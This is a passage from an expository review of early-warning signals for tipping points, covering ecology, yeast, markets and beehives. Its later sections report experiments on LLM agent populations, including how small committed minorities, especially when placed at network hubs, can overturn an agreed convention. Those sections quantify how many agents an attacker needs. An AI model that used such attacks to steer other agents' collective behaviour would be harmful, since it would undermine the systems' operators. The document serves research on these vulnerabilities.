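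Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025), in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, found that averaging the variances of individual nodes worked better than using covariances between pairs. They were testing the idea that nodes also become more closely correlated with one another before a tipping point, and that this would make a better signal.

### When no signal should appear

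The derivation assumes that r falls gradually while small random pushes reveal its value, so it doesn't cover sudden shocks or conditions that change too fast. As Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen state the requirement, the random pushes must come and go much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than the outside condition changes.

Even a slow approach to a tipping point can pass unnoticed if an observer measures the wrong thing. A lake or a climate has many variables, and near a saddle-node bifurcation only one combination of them loses stability. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen call that combination X and consider an observer who instead records Z, a mixture of X and a stable variable Y:

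Z = cos θ × X + sin θ × Y

θ is the angle between the direction being measured and the direction that matters. If X and Y vary independently, the variance of Z is cos²θ times the variance of X plus sin²θ times the variance of Y. Suppose X's contribution rises from 0.5 to 5, as in the earlier example, while Y's stays at 10. The variance of Z then rises from 10.5 to 15, an increase of 43% instead of tenfold. The autocorrelation of Z is the average of X's and Y's autocorrelations, weighted by their contributions to the variance. If Y's autocorrelation is 0.2, Z's rises only from 0.21 to 0.43. An observer with 50 measurements at the start and 50 at the end could miss both increases.

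The signal does eventually appear unless θ is exactly 90 degrees, but only when the tipping point is very close. Anyone who mistakes Z for X will also overestimate the remaining distance. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal is not evidence of safety. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) had already found this problem in ecology. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* describes fairly simple ecological models in which the most common signals do not appear before a collapse, because of the directions in which those systems lose stability. Predicting whether a signal will appear requires knowing the mathematical structure of the approaching bifurcation, which, as they point out, researchers often learn only after the collapse.

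The derivation also assumes that each random push is independent of the last, but real disturbances persist. A warm day, for example, tends to follow another warm day. Under such "red" noise, the autocorrelation is higher from the start. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that both signals still rise towards the tipping point, but that detecting the change requires longer records.

Cascades shorten the warning in another way. Ashwin and colleagues modelled a slow upstream system that pushes a faster downstream one. In some cases, the downstream system tips while the upstream one is still collapsing. Before the upstream collapse begins, the downstream system moves toward its threshold too slowly, if at all, to give a useful trend. If an outside condition drifts for a century and the upstream system then takes ten years to tip, someone who monitors only the downstream system has less than ten years'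 warning, however long the records go back.

### When signals appear without a collapse

The formula V = σ²/2r shows one way that rising variance can be a false alarm. The variance doubles if r halves, but it also doubles if σ² doubles and r stays the same, as might happen to a lake in a decade of stormier weather. Autocorrelation does not depend on σ, so it provides a partial check, but it can rise even if r stays the same when the weather becomes more persistent.

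*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows that Kendall's τ, the usual measure of a signal's strength, can be misleading. A simulated process with steadily growing variance but no tipping point had an average τ of 0.87, higher than the 0.78 for a two-state model that was approaching a tipping point.

Masuda's remedy uses the shape of the rise in variance. Near a bifurcation, the variance should accelerate along a curve of the form a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b, where u is the changing condition, u_c is its critical value, and a, b and γ are fitted constants. The method raises an alarm when this curve fits much better than a straight line three times in a row. It detected 93% to 100% of approaching transitions in seven simulated set-ups, and raised no alarm in 100 runs of each of two systems without a tipping point. However, the variance in one of those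 two systems rose in a straight line, which is the alternative the method tests against. Noise that grew at an accelerating rate would presumably be harder to distinguish from an approaching transition.

Estimates of where the tipping point lay were much less reliable. Depending on the set-up, between 21% and 91% of them were off by no more than a tenth of the scanned range. The method also used up to 5,000 measurements, 100 at each of up to 50 settings of the condition, and few field studies could collect that many.

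A real loss of stability can also reverse. In one simulation by Ashwin and colleagues, the outside condition moved close to its threshold and then turned back. The measurements correctly tracked a real slowing, but a forecast that extended the trend wrongly predicted a collapse. Other false alarms result from the type of system. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) describes classes of systems that always show early-warning signals although they have no critical transition.

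### Yeast and financial markets

The clearest success comes from a laboratory experiment on budding yeast. The yeast breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so neighbours share the resulting sugar. A dense population thrives, but a sparse one can't produce enough and dies out. The system therefore has two stable states with a threshold between them. Dai and colleagues controlled the death rate by diluting the cultures. A dilution factor of 1,400 leaves one cell in 1,400. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, a reanalysis of their data, puts the critical dilution factor at 1,600 and compares the trends of several indicators as the cultures approached it. The data included repeated cultures at each dilution factor, so error bars could be calculated, which is rarely possible with a single natural population.

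A related study, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, describes experiments in which researchers disturbed yeast populations and measured how quickly they recovered. The populations were stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and went extinct at 1,600, and a model fitted to the measurements placed the tipping point at about 1,505. Noise obscured the measurements more as populations got closer to the threshold. The researchers also had to watch these populations longer to tell whether they were stable, so a warning system would need more observation time as the tipping point approaches and less time remains.

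Yeast is close to the most favourable case one could design, because the experimenters knew which condition mattered, changed it in steps, kept it constant while they measured, and recorded the quantity that collapses. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* lists reported signs of slowing outside the laboratory, including in lake food webs, before abrupt climate changes in the distant past and before the onset of depression in patients. There is less evidence for the specific mathematical prediction that variance diverges near a tipping point. In the paper on sample variance, Masuda notes that few experiments have shown this. The successful ones relied on only a handful of settings or found a variance that stayed high for a while, without the accelerating climb that theory predicts.

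The record in financial markets is more ambiguous. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability rose strongly before every known crash in its data. But the study found no critical slowing down, so the rise had some other cause. It also found seven strong rises that were not followed by a crash, and signs that such false alarms were becoming more common.

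### The error of studying only collapses

The market study's signal would have seemed perfect if the study had looked only at crashes. Much of the evidence for early-warning signals is weak because it does look only at collapses. Researchers often begin with a famous one and search the preceding records for a trend.

Studying only populations that collapsed can make a warning signal look more reliable than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that five in every 100 fish populations collapse within a decade, and that variance rises before 80% of the collapses but also rises in 40% of the populations that survive. A study of only the collapsed populations would find the signal in four out of five cases. A manager watching all 100 populations would see four correct alarms and 38 false ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct. Confusing the chance of a signal given a collapse with the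 chance of a collapse given a signal is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

Studying only systems that collapsed can produce early-warning signals even where no stability was lost. If 1,000 populations have the same constant r, a few may still die out by chance. Before it dies out, such a population has usually had a run of bad years that pushed it further from equilibrium. During that run, successive measurements become more alike and their variance rises, just as they would if recovery were slowing. Someone who studies only the populations that died out will find early-warning signals in many of them.

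Ashwin and colleagues warn that a researcher with enough freedom to choose what to measure, how to filter it and where to set the threshold can tune an early-warning signal so that it is accurate for past tipping points but fails on future ones.

People who manage living populations have to judge warning signals without knowing the outcome. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* found no early-warning signals in two threatened bird species. The birds might have been safe, or they might have been heading for a decline that the signals had missed, and the study could not determine which. The paper contrasts this with simulations and laboratory cultures, where researchers judge a signal after they know the outcome.

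### The honey-bee test

A fair test of an early-warning signal needs both systems that collapsed and systems that survived, observed in the same way. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) uses data on both. In a 2018 experiment in northern Italy, five beehives were heavily infested with *Varroa* mites and collapsed, while five others nearby were treated and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. An earlier study had proposed temperature as a proxy for colony health because bees keep the hive near 35 °C in summer.

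Proverbio and colleagues first checked whether a warning was possible in principle. In three models of a bee colony, a rising death rate among foraging bees led to a transcritical bifurcation, in which the healthy state shrinks smoothly to zero instead of vanishing abruptly. Slowing should occur at this bifurcation. They then simulated the simplest model with random noise. With 10,000 days of data, the variance and the autocorrelation gave significant trends, but only after about 1,600 days, whereas mite-infested colonies can collapse within a year or two. With one year of data, no lasting signal appeared, however often they sampled.

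For the real hives, they scored each signal by how well it separated the two groups. On this scale, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. A score below 0.5 means the survivors tended to show the stronger trend.

| Signal | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

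Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as theory predicts, but they rose in healthy hives too. The best signal was a falling hive temperature. Even that result is weak, because with five hives in each group, chance alone moves such a score by about 0.19 either way, so none of the six figures differs clearly from 0.5. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, though a signal that separated the groups well would have stood out.

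Using the same ten hives, Proverbio and colleagues chose the best threshold for falling mean temperature and recorded when each hive stayed past it for at least five days. Autumn was cooling all the hives, and with 20-minute readings all ten triggered an alert between late August and late October, including the five that survived. With daily averages, all five survivors triggered an alert, but only three of the five hives that collapsed did.

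Several of the theoretical limits seem to have applied. Temperature was an indirect measure, and in some hives it held steady from August to October while the colony shrank. The noise was strongly red. The theory also assumes a slow approach to the tipping point, but deaths from mites, food shortages or bad weather may have changed too quickly for that.

### Conditions for a useful warning

Proverbio and colleagues separate three questions that studies often merge: whether a system can slow down before it collapses, whether anyone can detect the slowing in the available data, and whether detecting it helps predict which systems will collapse. In theory, the hives can slow down before they collapse, but in practice researchers could neither detect the slowing in the available data nor use it to predict which hives would collapse.

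By a rough calculation, an observer needs about 200 measurements before r halves from 1 to 0.5 and 200 after it to have a four-in-five chance of noticing the change. The measurements are taken one per unit of time, and r has to stay almost constant during each set. If the unit is a week, each set takes nearly four years. Measuring more often helps only up to a point, because extra readings between disturbances add little. Even continuous recording would take almost two years on each side. The signals therefore suit systems that recover in hours or days and whose conditions change over years. For systems that recover slowly, an observer would need to measure many comparable ones at once.

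A forecast also has to assume that the trend will continue. Ashwin and colleagues list this as a separate condition, because even a close fit to a long decline in stability doesn't guarantee that the decline will continue until the tipping point. Even in their simplest simulated case, with a steady push and little noise, the forecasts were skilful only shortly before the transition and over short horizons. Knowing what drives the change, and whether it is likely to stop, may matter as much as the statistical fit.

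How accurate a warning must be depends on what people will do with it. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that even an unreliable alert could help a beekeeper if it came a month early and left time for preventive action. Acting on a false alarm in a financial market could cost far more, and the study of crashes concludes that regulators would have to weigh those costs before basing policy on rising variability.

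## Experiments on overturning a convention among AI agents

A population of AI agents is easier to experiment on than a beehive because a researcher can restart it from the same state hundreds of times and disturb it slightly more each time. In most of these experiments, the stable state is a convention and the disturbance comes from a committed minority. A convention is an arbitrary choice that works only because others make it too, such as which side of the road to drive on or how to label a file.

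### Playing the naming game

In the naming game, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Both agents gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five results in the prompt before choosing its next word. The prompt doesn't mention a wider population, so no agent is trying to bring about general agreement.

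Suppose the words are Q and M and every agent runs on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta. An agent with an empty memory picks each word about half the time. Agent 1 says Q, agent 2 says M, and both lose 50 points. Agents 3 and 4 both say M and gain 100. The program then pairs agent 1 with agent 3. In the study's records, an agent that has just failed with Q against M switches to M 95% of the time, and one that has just succeeded with M repeats it 99% of the time. These two will therefore agree on M about 94% of the time. Agent 2, which failed with M against Q, will almost certainly say Q to its next partner. After many such meetings, one word gets ahead, and its lead grows as more agents remember succeeding with it.

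### How large a minority theory and people require

Simpler rules give an exact threshold. In the model that Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) analysed in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, an agent holds word A, word B or both. A speaker says one of its words. If the listener already has that word, both drop any other; if not, the listener adds it. Everyone starts with B except a committed share p, which holds A and never changes. Let y be the share of agents that hold only B once a large, well-mixed population has come to rest, and let z be its square root. Apart from complete agreement on A, the resting states satisfy

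z³ − (2 − p/2)z + 1 + p/2 = 0

With no committed agents, y can be 1, the stable state, or 0.38, the edge of its basin of attraction. When 5% of agents are committed, the two values are 0.89 and 0.45. They meet at 0.65 when the committed share, p, reaches 9.79%. Above that share, neither value exists and the whole population moves to A. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives this critical mass as "around 10%" for this kind of model.

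Below the threshold, a finite population still switches eventually, because a long enough run of chance meetings will push it past the tipping point. The expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents below the threshold, but only logarithmically above it. Any experiment with a time limit therefore measures the critical mass for that time limit. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) let committed agents move around a network of simple rule-following agents, and found that in many set-ups the minority always won if the simulation ran long enough.

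Among people, it took a minority larger than 10% to overturn a convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30 and paid them when they gave a pictured face the same name as a random partner did. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began to insist on another. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31%, most members had switched. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

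The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold for this game lies between the two. Centola and colleagues explain it with a model in which people use their last dozen or so meetings to choose the name they expect to pay best. The model predicts a threshold of 24.3% for large groups, and a lower one if people have shorter memories. The researchers don't expect 25% to hold everywhere, and note that emotional attachment to a custom could make it harder to change. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) cites an analysis of changes in English and Spanish in which far smaller committed minorities, of 0.3%, prevailed.

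### Language-model agents: from 2% to 67%

Flint Ashery and colleagues first tested whether conventions would form. They gave 24 agents a choice of ten letters. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole population was using the same letter by about round 15, without a coordinator. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Agreement also emerged among 200 Llama 3 agents, and when agents could choose from all 26 letters.

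Some letters won far more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference. With only Q and M to choose from, all four models picked each about equally at first, yet populations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs. Llama 2 populations did so in 36 runs and Claude populations in 26, though the Claude result could be chance. The bias comes from how agents react to their history. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing a single agent with an empty memory can't detect this collective bias.

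For the tipping experiments, they filled every agent's memory with successes on one word and then added agents that always said the other.

| Model | Agents | Needed to overturn the favoured word | Needed to overturn the other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |

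The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q on their own, so Q was never a stable state for them. The often-quoted range of 2% to 67% mixes different set-ups. The Llama 3 agents remembered three results instead of five, and were tested in three runs per experiment instead of ten. In the other experiments, the population had 30 rounds to switch. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. There is much better evidence that the number of agents required depends on the model and on the word being challenged, since it ranged from none to ten within a single model.

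### Population size

Running thousands of live language models is expensive, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated them with lookup tables in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five results can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers presented each memory to a model and recorded the probability that it would choose each word. To simulate an agent's move, the program finds the agent's memory in the resulting table, called a policy, and draws a word at random with the recorded probabilities. Simulations with these tables closely matched games between live models.

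The researchers extracted policies from Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's Phi-4 and the Qwen model QwQ-32B, for eleven word pairs taken mostly from a benchmark of social stereotypes. The winner became more predictable as the population grew. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that "African" won rose from 63% to 100%. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so small asymmetries in the policy determine the winner. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and word pair.

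Group size can also reverse the result. A single Llama agent leans towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". NERDS (2026), a Copenhagen research group that took part, describes the size at which outcomes become certain as a tipping point. This is the size above which chance no longer affects the outcome. It isn't a tipping point in the stricter sense, because the growth in population doesn't reinforce itself. The "misalignment" in the paper's title means only that a group settles on something other than what its members would choose alone. City St George's, the London university where the work was based, says it does not mean a departure from human values.

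The mean-field equations for these policies give a more useful result for anyone worried about attacks. For most combinations of model and words, either both conventions are stable or only the favoured one is. If only the favoured one is stable, a large population will abandon the other word even without committed agents, as Llama 3.1 abandoned Q.

### What changes on a network

All these language-model experiments used well-mixed populations. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put the same four sets of policies on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They compared four patterns of contact:

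- a well-mixed population
- a heterogeneous network, in which agents have at least four links and 8.6 on average, but a few hubs have up to 100 (in a population of 10,000)
- a nearly even network, with at least four links each and 4.8 on average
- a regular network, with exactly four links each

For GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ, agreement came fastest in the well-mixed population and slowest on the regular network. On the regular network, QwQ agents took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as in the well-mixed population, depending on the pair of words. This delay shrank quickly as links were added. When each agent had 16 links, QwQ agents took at most 1.8 times as long for any pair. Llama showed no consistent pattern.

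Agents that keep meeting the same few partners can agree on a word that is losing elsewhere, and then keep one another from changing. Passaro and colleagues tested this on the heterogeneous network by reshuffling all the links before every meeting. In the ten slowest cases, agreement took 45% less time with reshuffling.

The network occasionally changed the winner too. Of 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, 40 had the same usual winner on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. "She" beat "he" in at least 95% of well-mixed runs, but on the regular network "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all of them with 100,000. The reversal grew stronger with population size, so chance can't explain it. Large well-mixed populations of Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old", but they always did on the regular and nearly even networks. Reshuffling the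 links removed that effect.

### Hubs and the critical mass

The attack experiments used 10,000 agents. Every ordinary agent started with a memory full of successes on one word, while a fixed share of agents said only the other. Passaro and colleagues define the critical fraction as the smallest committed share at which the population flips in at least half of 200 runs. They located it to within one percentage point, for both words of every pair. On the heterogeneous network, it depended heavily on where the committed agents were:

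| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass | Their share of all link ends |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | about 16% |
| Random | 16.0% | about 16% |
| Low-degree agents | 34.9% | about 17% |

The last column, a rough calculation from the degrees given in the paper, suggests why position matters. If every link is equally likely to be used, an agent with 50 links takes part in ten times as many meetings as an agent with five. An attack through hubs needs a sixth as many agents as a random one, but all three attacks account for almost the same share of meetings. The same calculation for the nearly even network gives about 13% for all three positions, although the median critical masses there are 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4%. A minority seems to need a certain share of meetings, and it can reach that share with the fewest agents by using hubs.

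Earlier theory agrees with this result. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, found that very active committed agents can succeed with about a tenth as many members as a random minority needs. The result is also compatible with Watts's finding that hubs are hard to convert under a threshold rule, because here the attacker controls the hubs from the start.

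The share of agents needed to overturn a convention varies enormously around the medians. QwQ agents that have settled on one word of the pair "gay" and "straight" switch to the other when 0.1% of agents, placed at hubs, insist on it. In the opposite direction, 98% of agents have to insist, even when they fill the hubs first. Across all the experiments, 27 cases needed at least 95% of agents to insist, and 15 needed none. An operator who knew only the 3% median could badly overestimate or underestimate the share needed in a particular system.

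### Why a well-mixed test can mislead

Even when committed agents sit at random positions, sparse networks are often easier to tip. These are the median critical masses for the two extremes:

| Model | Favoured word, well-mixed | Favoured word, regular network | Other word, well-mixed | Other word, regular network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |
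| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

An attacker needs 29% of Phi-4 agents to overturn the favoured word in a well-mixed population, but only 13% on the regular network. Testing only a well-mixed population would therefore overestimate how many agents an attacker needs on the network. A likely reason for the difference is that a sparse network spreads the pressure unevenly. If 10% of agents are committed, each agent in a well-mixed population hears the new word from them in about 10% of its meetings. On the regular network, where each agent has four links, about one agent in 20 happens to have two or more committed contacts and so hears the new word in at least half of its meetings. These agents can switch early and then influence their other neighbours.

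The pattern held clearly in only five of the eight combinations of model and word in the table. For Llama's favoured word it ran the other way, so a well-mixed test would understate robustness there. *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (2013) had already shown that sparse links shift the tipping point in the simple naming game, but the direction of the shift for a given language model apparently has to be measured. Whatever the model, a well-mixed test also can't measure how easy an attack through hubs would be, because its population has no hubs.

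Another limitation is that the links in the simulated networks are random, whereas real teams tend to form clusters. Mistry and colleagues found that divisions between communities make it harder for a committed minority to win, so a clustered population could be more robust than any of the four tested here.

### How far the results carry over

Using only two words and a short memory keeps the policy table small but limits what can happen. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran live agents on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, in groups of 16 with three links each and ten letters to choose from. More centralised networks tended to keep several competing conventions, so an attacker would have no single convention to overturn. Remembering ten results instead of two made decentralised networks settle more slowly and centralised ones settle faster. A critical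 mass measured with a memory of five may therefore not hold for agents that keep long records. Passaro and colleagues add that a larger set of words opens indirect routes from one convention to another, which changes how difficult an attack is.

*The models are old*, from between 2023 and early 2025, and the policies record a model's first answer, because the prompt asks for the choice before the reason. A current agent that thinks before it acts might notice that a few partners never change their word, and discount them. Or it might realise sooner that the group is shifting to a new word, and switch early. A policy table can't show which is more likely, because it contains only the reactions of the model it came from.

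*Nothing is at stake* beyond points, and neither word is wrong. This matters more than the size of the vocabulary. The buying agents from the first example can check a price of $40 against an invoice, but agents choosing between M and Q have no correct answer to check against. The results should apply best to arbitrary choices, such as file formats, labels and the order in which agents act, and least well to facts that an agent can look up.

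Agents also form such habits outside the game. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes Emergence World, an experiment that followed eight small populations for days and weeks. In one population, agents began to call independent reviewers "cold hands", and others adopted the phrase, though nobody had asked for or rewarded new expressions. It is unknown how many dissenters it would take to displace a habit like this.

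### No one looked for a warning

None of the experiments with committed minorities tested for an early-warning signal before the flip. The researchers added the whole minority at once, held its size fixed and recorded the outcome, so there was no gradual build-up to measure.

A slower version of the experiment, in which the minority grows one agent at a time, is worth trying because it should cause critical slowing down if the population behaves like the 2011 model, whose tipping point is a saddle-node bifurcation. The stability formula that Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues derive implies that the return rate r falls from 1 with no committed agents to 0.39 when they make up 5% of the population and 0.12 at 9%, and reaches zero at the threshold.

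Flint Ashery and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they put one committed agent into populations that had settled on the favoured word. Llama 3.1 agents strayed from that word now and then, with or without the committed agent, but kept returning to it. Llama 3 agents never strayed when left alone, but with the committed agent present, some of them briefly had memories containing only successes with the other word. This check used only one committed agent, so it can't show whether recovery slows as a committed minority approaches the critical mass.

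## Experiments on predicting a cascade from one agent's behaviour

A researcher can measure in advance how readily a language-model agent follows others, by asking it the same question hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts. Sociologists usually have to infer how readily people follow one another from past events, because people remember earlier trials, lose interest and act differently in a laboratory. A researcher could, for example, ask one buying agent 200 times which price it would enter if six of its ten colleagues showed $40. Repeating this for other numbers of colleagues gives a response curve, which is the probability that an agent adopts a behaviour given how many others already have. With the right curve, the equations of cascade theory should predict what a whole population will do, including where it tips.

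### Following a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured response curves for ten models. Each agent saw a list of all the other agents and the option each supported, then chose an option itself. The options were arbitrary letters, and the prompt didn't ask for agreement. Let m be the first option's lead, meaning the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the other. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

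P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the paper calls the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin. Suppose that 60% of agents support the first option, so m is 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent chooses it 69% of the time and the majority grows. With β = 0.5, the agent chooses it only 55% of the time and the majority shrinks. The dividing line is β = 1, so β plays the part of the loop gain.

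Complete agreement requires a larger β. Even when all the other agents agree, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β). So the expected number of dissenters among N agents falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as the group grew, although the models were no worse at simple counting tasks when the lists were longer. Groups therefore had a maximum size for reliable agreement: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its maximum at 1,000, the largest group in the study. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their limits are probably a poor guide to current ones. The effect of group size is more likely to hold, and it means that a curve measured in a group of 50 may be wrong for a group of 500.

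### Predicting which groups get stuck

In real choices, agents usually prefer one option. To account for this, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced m in the formula with m + h, where h is the agent's bias. An agent with h = 0.2 is undecided when its preferred option trails by 20 percentage points. They fitted β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels.

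If β is large and the bias h is small, a group can get stuck on the option its members disfavour, because each agent sees a majority for it. For β = 2, the theory allows this when h is below 0.27. To test the theory, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs of opinions per model and ten runs per pair. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they recovered.

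The same two numbers can also be used to predict how many stubborn agents it takes to tip a group. For β = 2 and no bias, the formula gives 19 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones. Across models and opinions, the observed tipping points clustered around the predictions. In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents flipped a group of 50. The group stayed flipped after the stubborn agents left because each remaining agent, though it had no memory, now saw a majority for the new option. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change.

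These are good predictions, but in both studies every agent saw every other agent. On a network, the number of others each agent sees can vary, for example from three to a hundred.

### A thousand agents and four posts

Baumann and Starnini measured how much that difference matters. All their agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and decided whether to share a political post. In the prompt, they described the agent as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, showed it the post, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked for a YES or NO answer. They used four posts, one each in favour of limiting migration, stopping migration, defunding the police and giving everybody the right to own a gun.

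The live simulations placed 1,000 agents on three kinds of network:

- a sparse random network, with a mean degree of 2
- a denser random network, with a mean degree of 5
- a hub network, with a mean degree of about 6, on which most agents had three to five contacts but a few had up to 155

Each cascade began with a randomly chosen group of agents, the seed, sharing the post. Every other agent decided whether to share when one of its contacts first did, and an agent that declined decided again each time another contact shared. Sharing was permanent. For nearly every combination of post and network, the researchers ran 100 cascades at each of 12 seed sizes, from 2% to 26% of agents. They counted a cascade as global if it reached half the population, and called the smallest seed that produced a global cascade the tipping seed.

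Separately, they measured the response curve. For each post, they tested 147 different numbers of contacts between 1 and 155, with every possible number of sharers among those contacts, and asked the model 200 times for each combination. This came to about two million queries per post.

The main finding is that the fraction of sharing contacts does not determine the response. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share almost never shared, with a probability of at most 0.01 for any post. An agent that saw 20 of 100 share did so with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. A fixed number of sharers doesn't fit either, as the points at which agents became more likely than not to share make clear:

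| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

Baumann and Starnini see this as agreeing with the earlier result on majorities, and it partly does. A smaller β flattens the curve, so a minority of 20% persuades an agent 23% of the time at β = 1 but 3% at β = 3. However, a flatter curve still crosses one half at an even split, whereas here the crossing point fell to about a tenth. The tasks also differ, since an account that hasn't shared a post isn't arguing against it.

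### From the response curve to a cascade

Write f(m, k) for the measured probability that an agent with k contacts shares when m of them have just been reported as sharing. Because an agent decides again at each new exposure, the calculation needs the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have:

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if the probability is 0.2 at the first sharer and 0.5 at the second, the probability that the agent has shared by the second is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

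The rest is a mean-field calculation that Gleeson and Cahalane published in 2007. Let s be the seed as a fraction of the population, pₖ the share of agents with k contacts, c the mean degree, and q the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. Then

q = s + (1 − s) × Σₖ (k pₖ / c) × A(k, q)

A(k, q) is the probability that an agent with k contacts has shared because of its other k − 1 contacts, each of which has shared with probability q. It is the average of F(m, k) over the possible numbers of sharers, weighted by their probabilities. A computer starts with q = 0, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the new q, and repeats until q stops changing. A similar sum then converts q into the final size of the cascade. The predicted size jumps at the tipping seed because the low value at which q settles for smaller seeds is no longer a solution.

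The calculation predicts these tipping seeds:

| Post | Sparse network | Denser network | Hub network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | none up to 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

In the live populations, the tipping seeds ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% on the denser network, very close to the prediction. On the hub network they ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, a little above the prediction. Baumann and Starnini attribute the differences near tipping points to the limited size of the population, because the theory assumes an unlimited number of agents.

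### The gun-rights post on the sparse network

Most posts needed a larger seed on the sparse network than on the denser one, but the gun-rights post needed a much smaller one. The difference comes from agents with very few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts shared a post, the agent shared it with probability 0.82 if it was the gun-rights post and at most 0.23 if it was any of the others. When one of only two contacts shared the gun-rights post, the agent almost always shared it too.

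Watts's cascade condition gives this post a reproduction number of 0.79. On this network, 27% of links lead to an agent with two contacts, which can pass the post to one other agent. Another 27% lead to an agent with three contacts, which can pass it to two. These two groups contribute 0.27 × 1 × 1.00 = 0.27 and 0.27 × 2 × 0.82 = 0.44 to the reproduction number. All better-connected agents together add only about 0.08. The other three posts have reproduction numbers between 0.03 and 0.33.

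Each sharer recruits an average of 0.79 more, which is below 1, so a single sharer shouldn't start a global cascade. But the chain still multiplies the seed almost fivefold before it fades, and by then some agents have seen two or three contacts share. A seed of 1.6%, or 16 agents in 1,000, is therefore predicted to be enough for the post to reach 73% of the population, most of the roughly 80% who are connected to one another. In the live population, the post reached half of the agents at a seed of about 3%, so the prediction was right that this cascade is unusually easy to start but put the tipping point too low.

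### Leaving out the number of contacts

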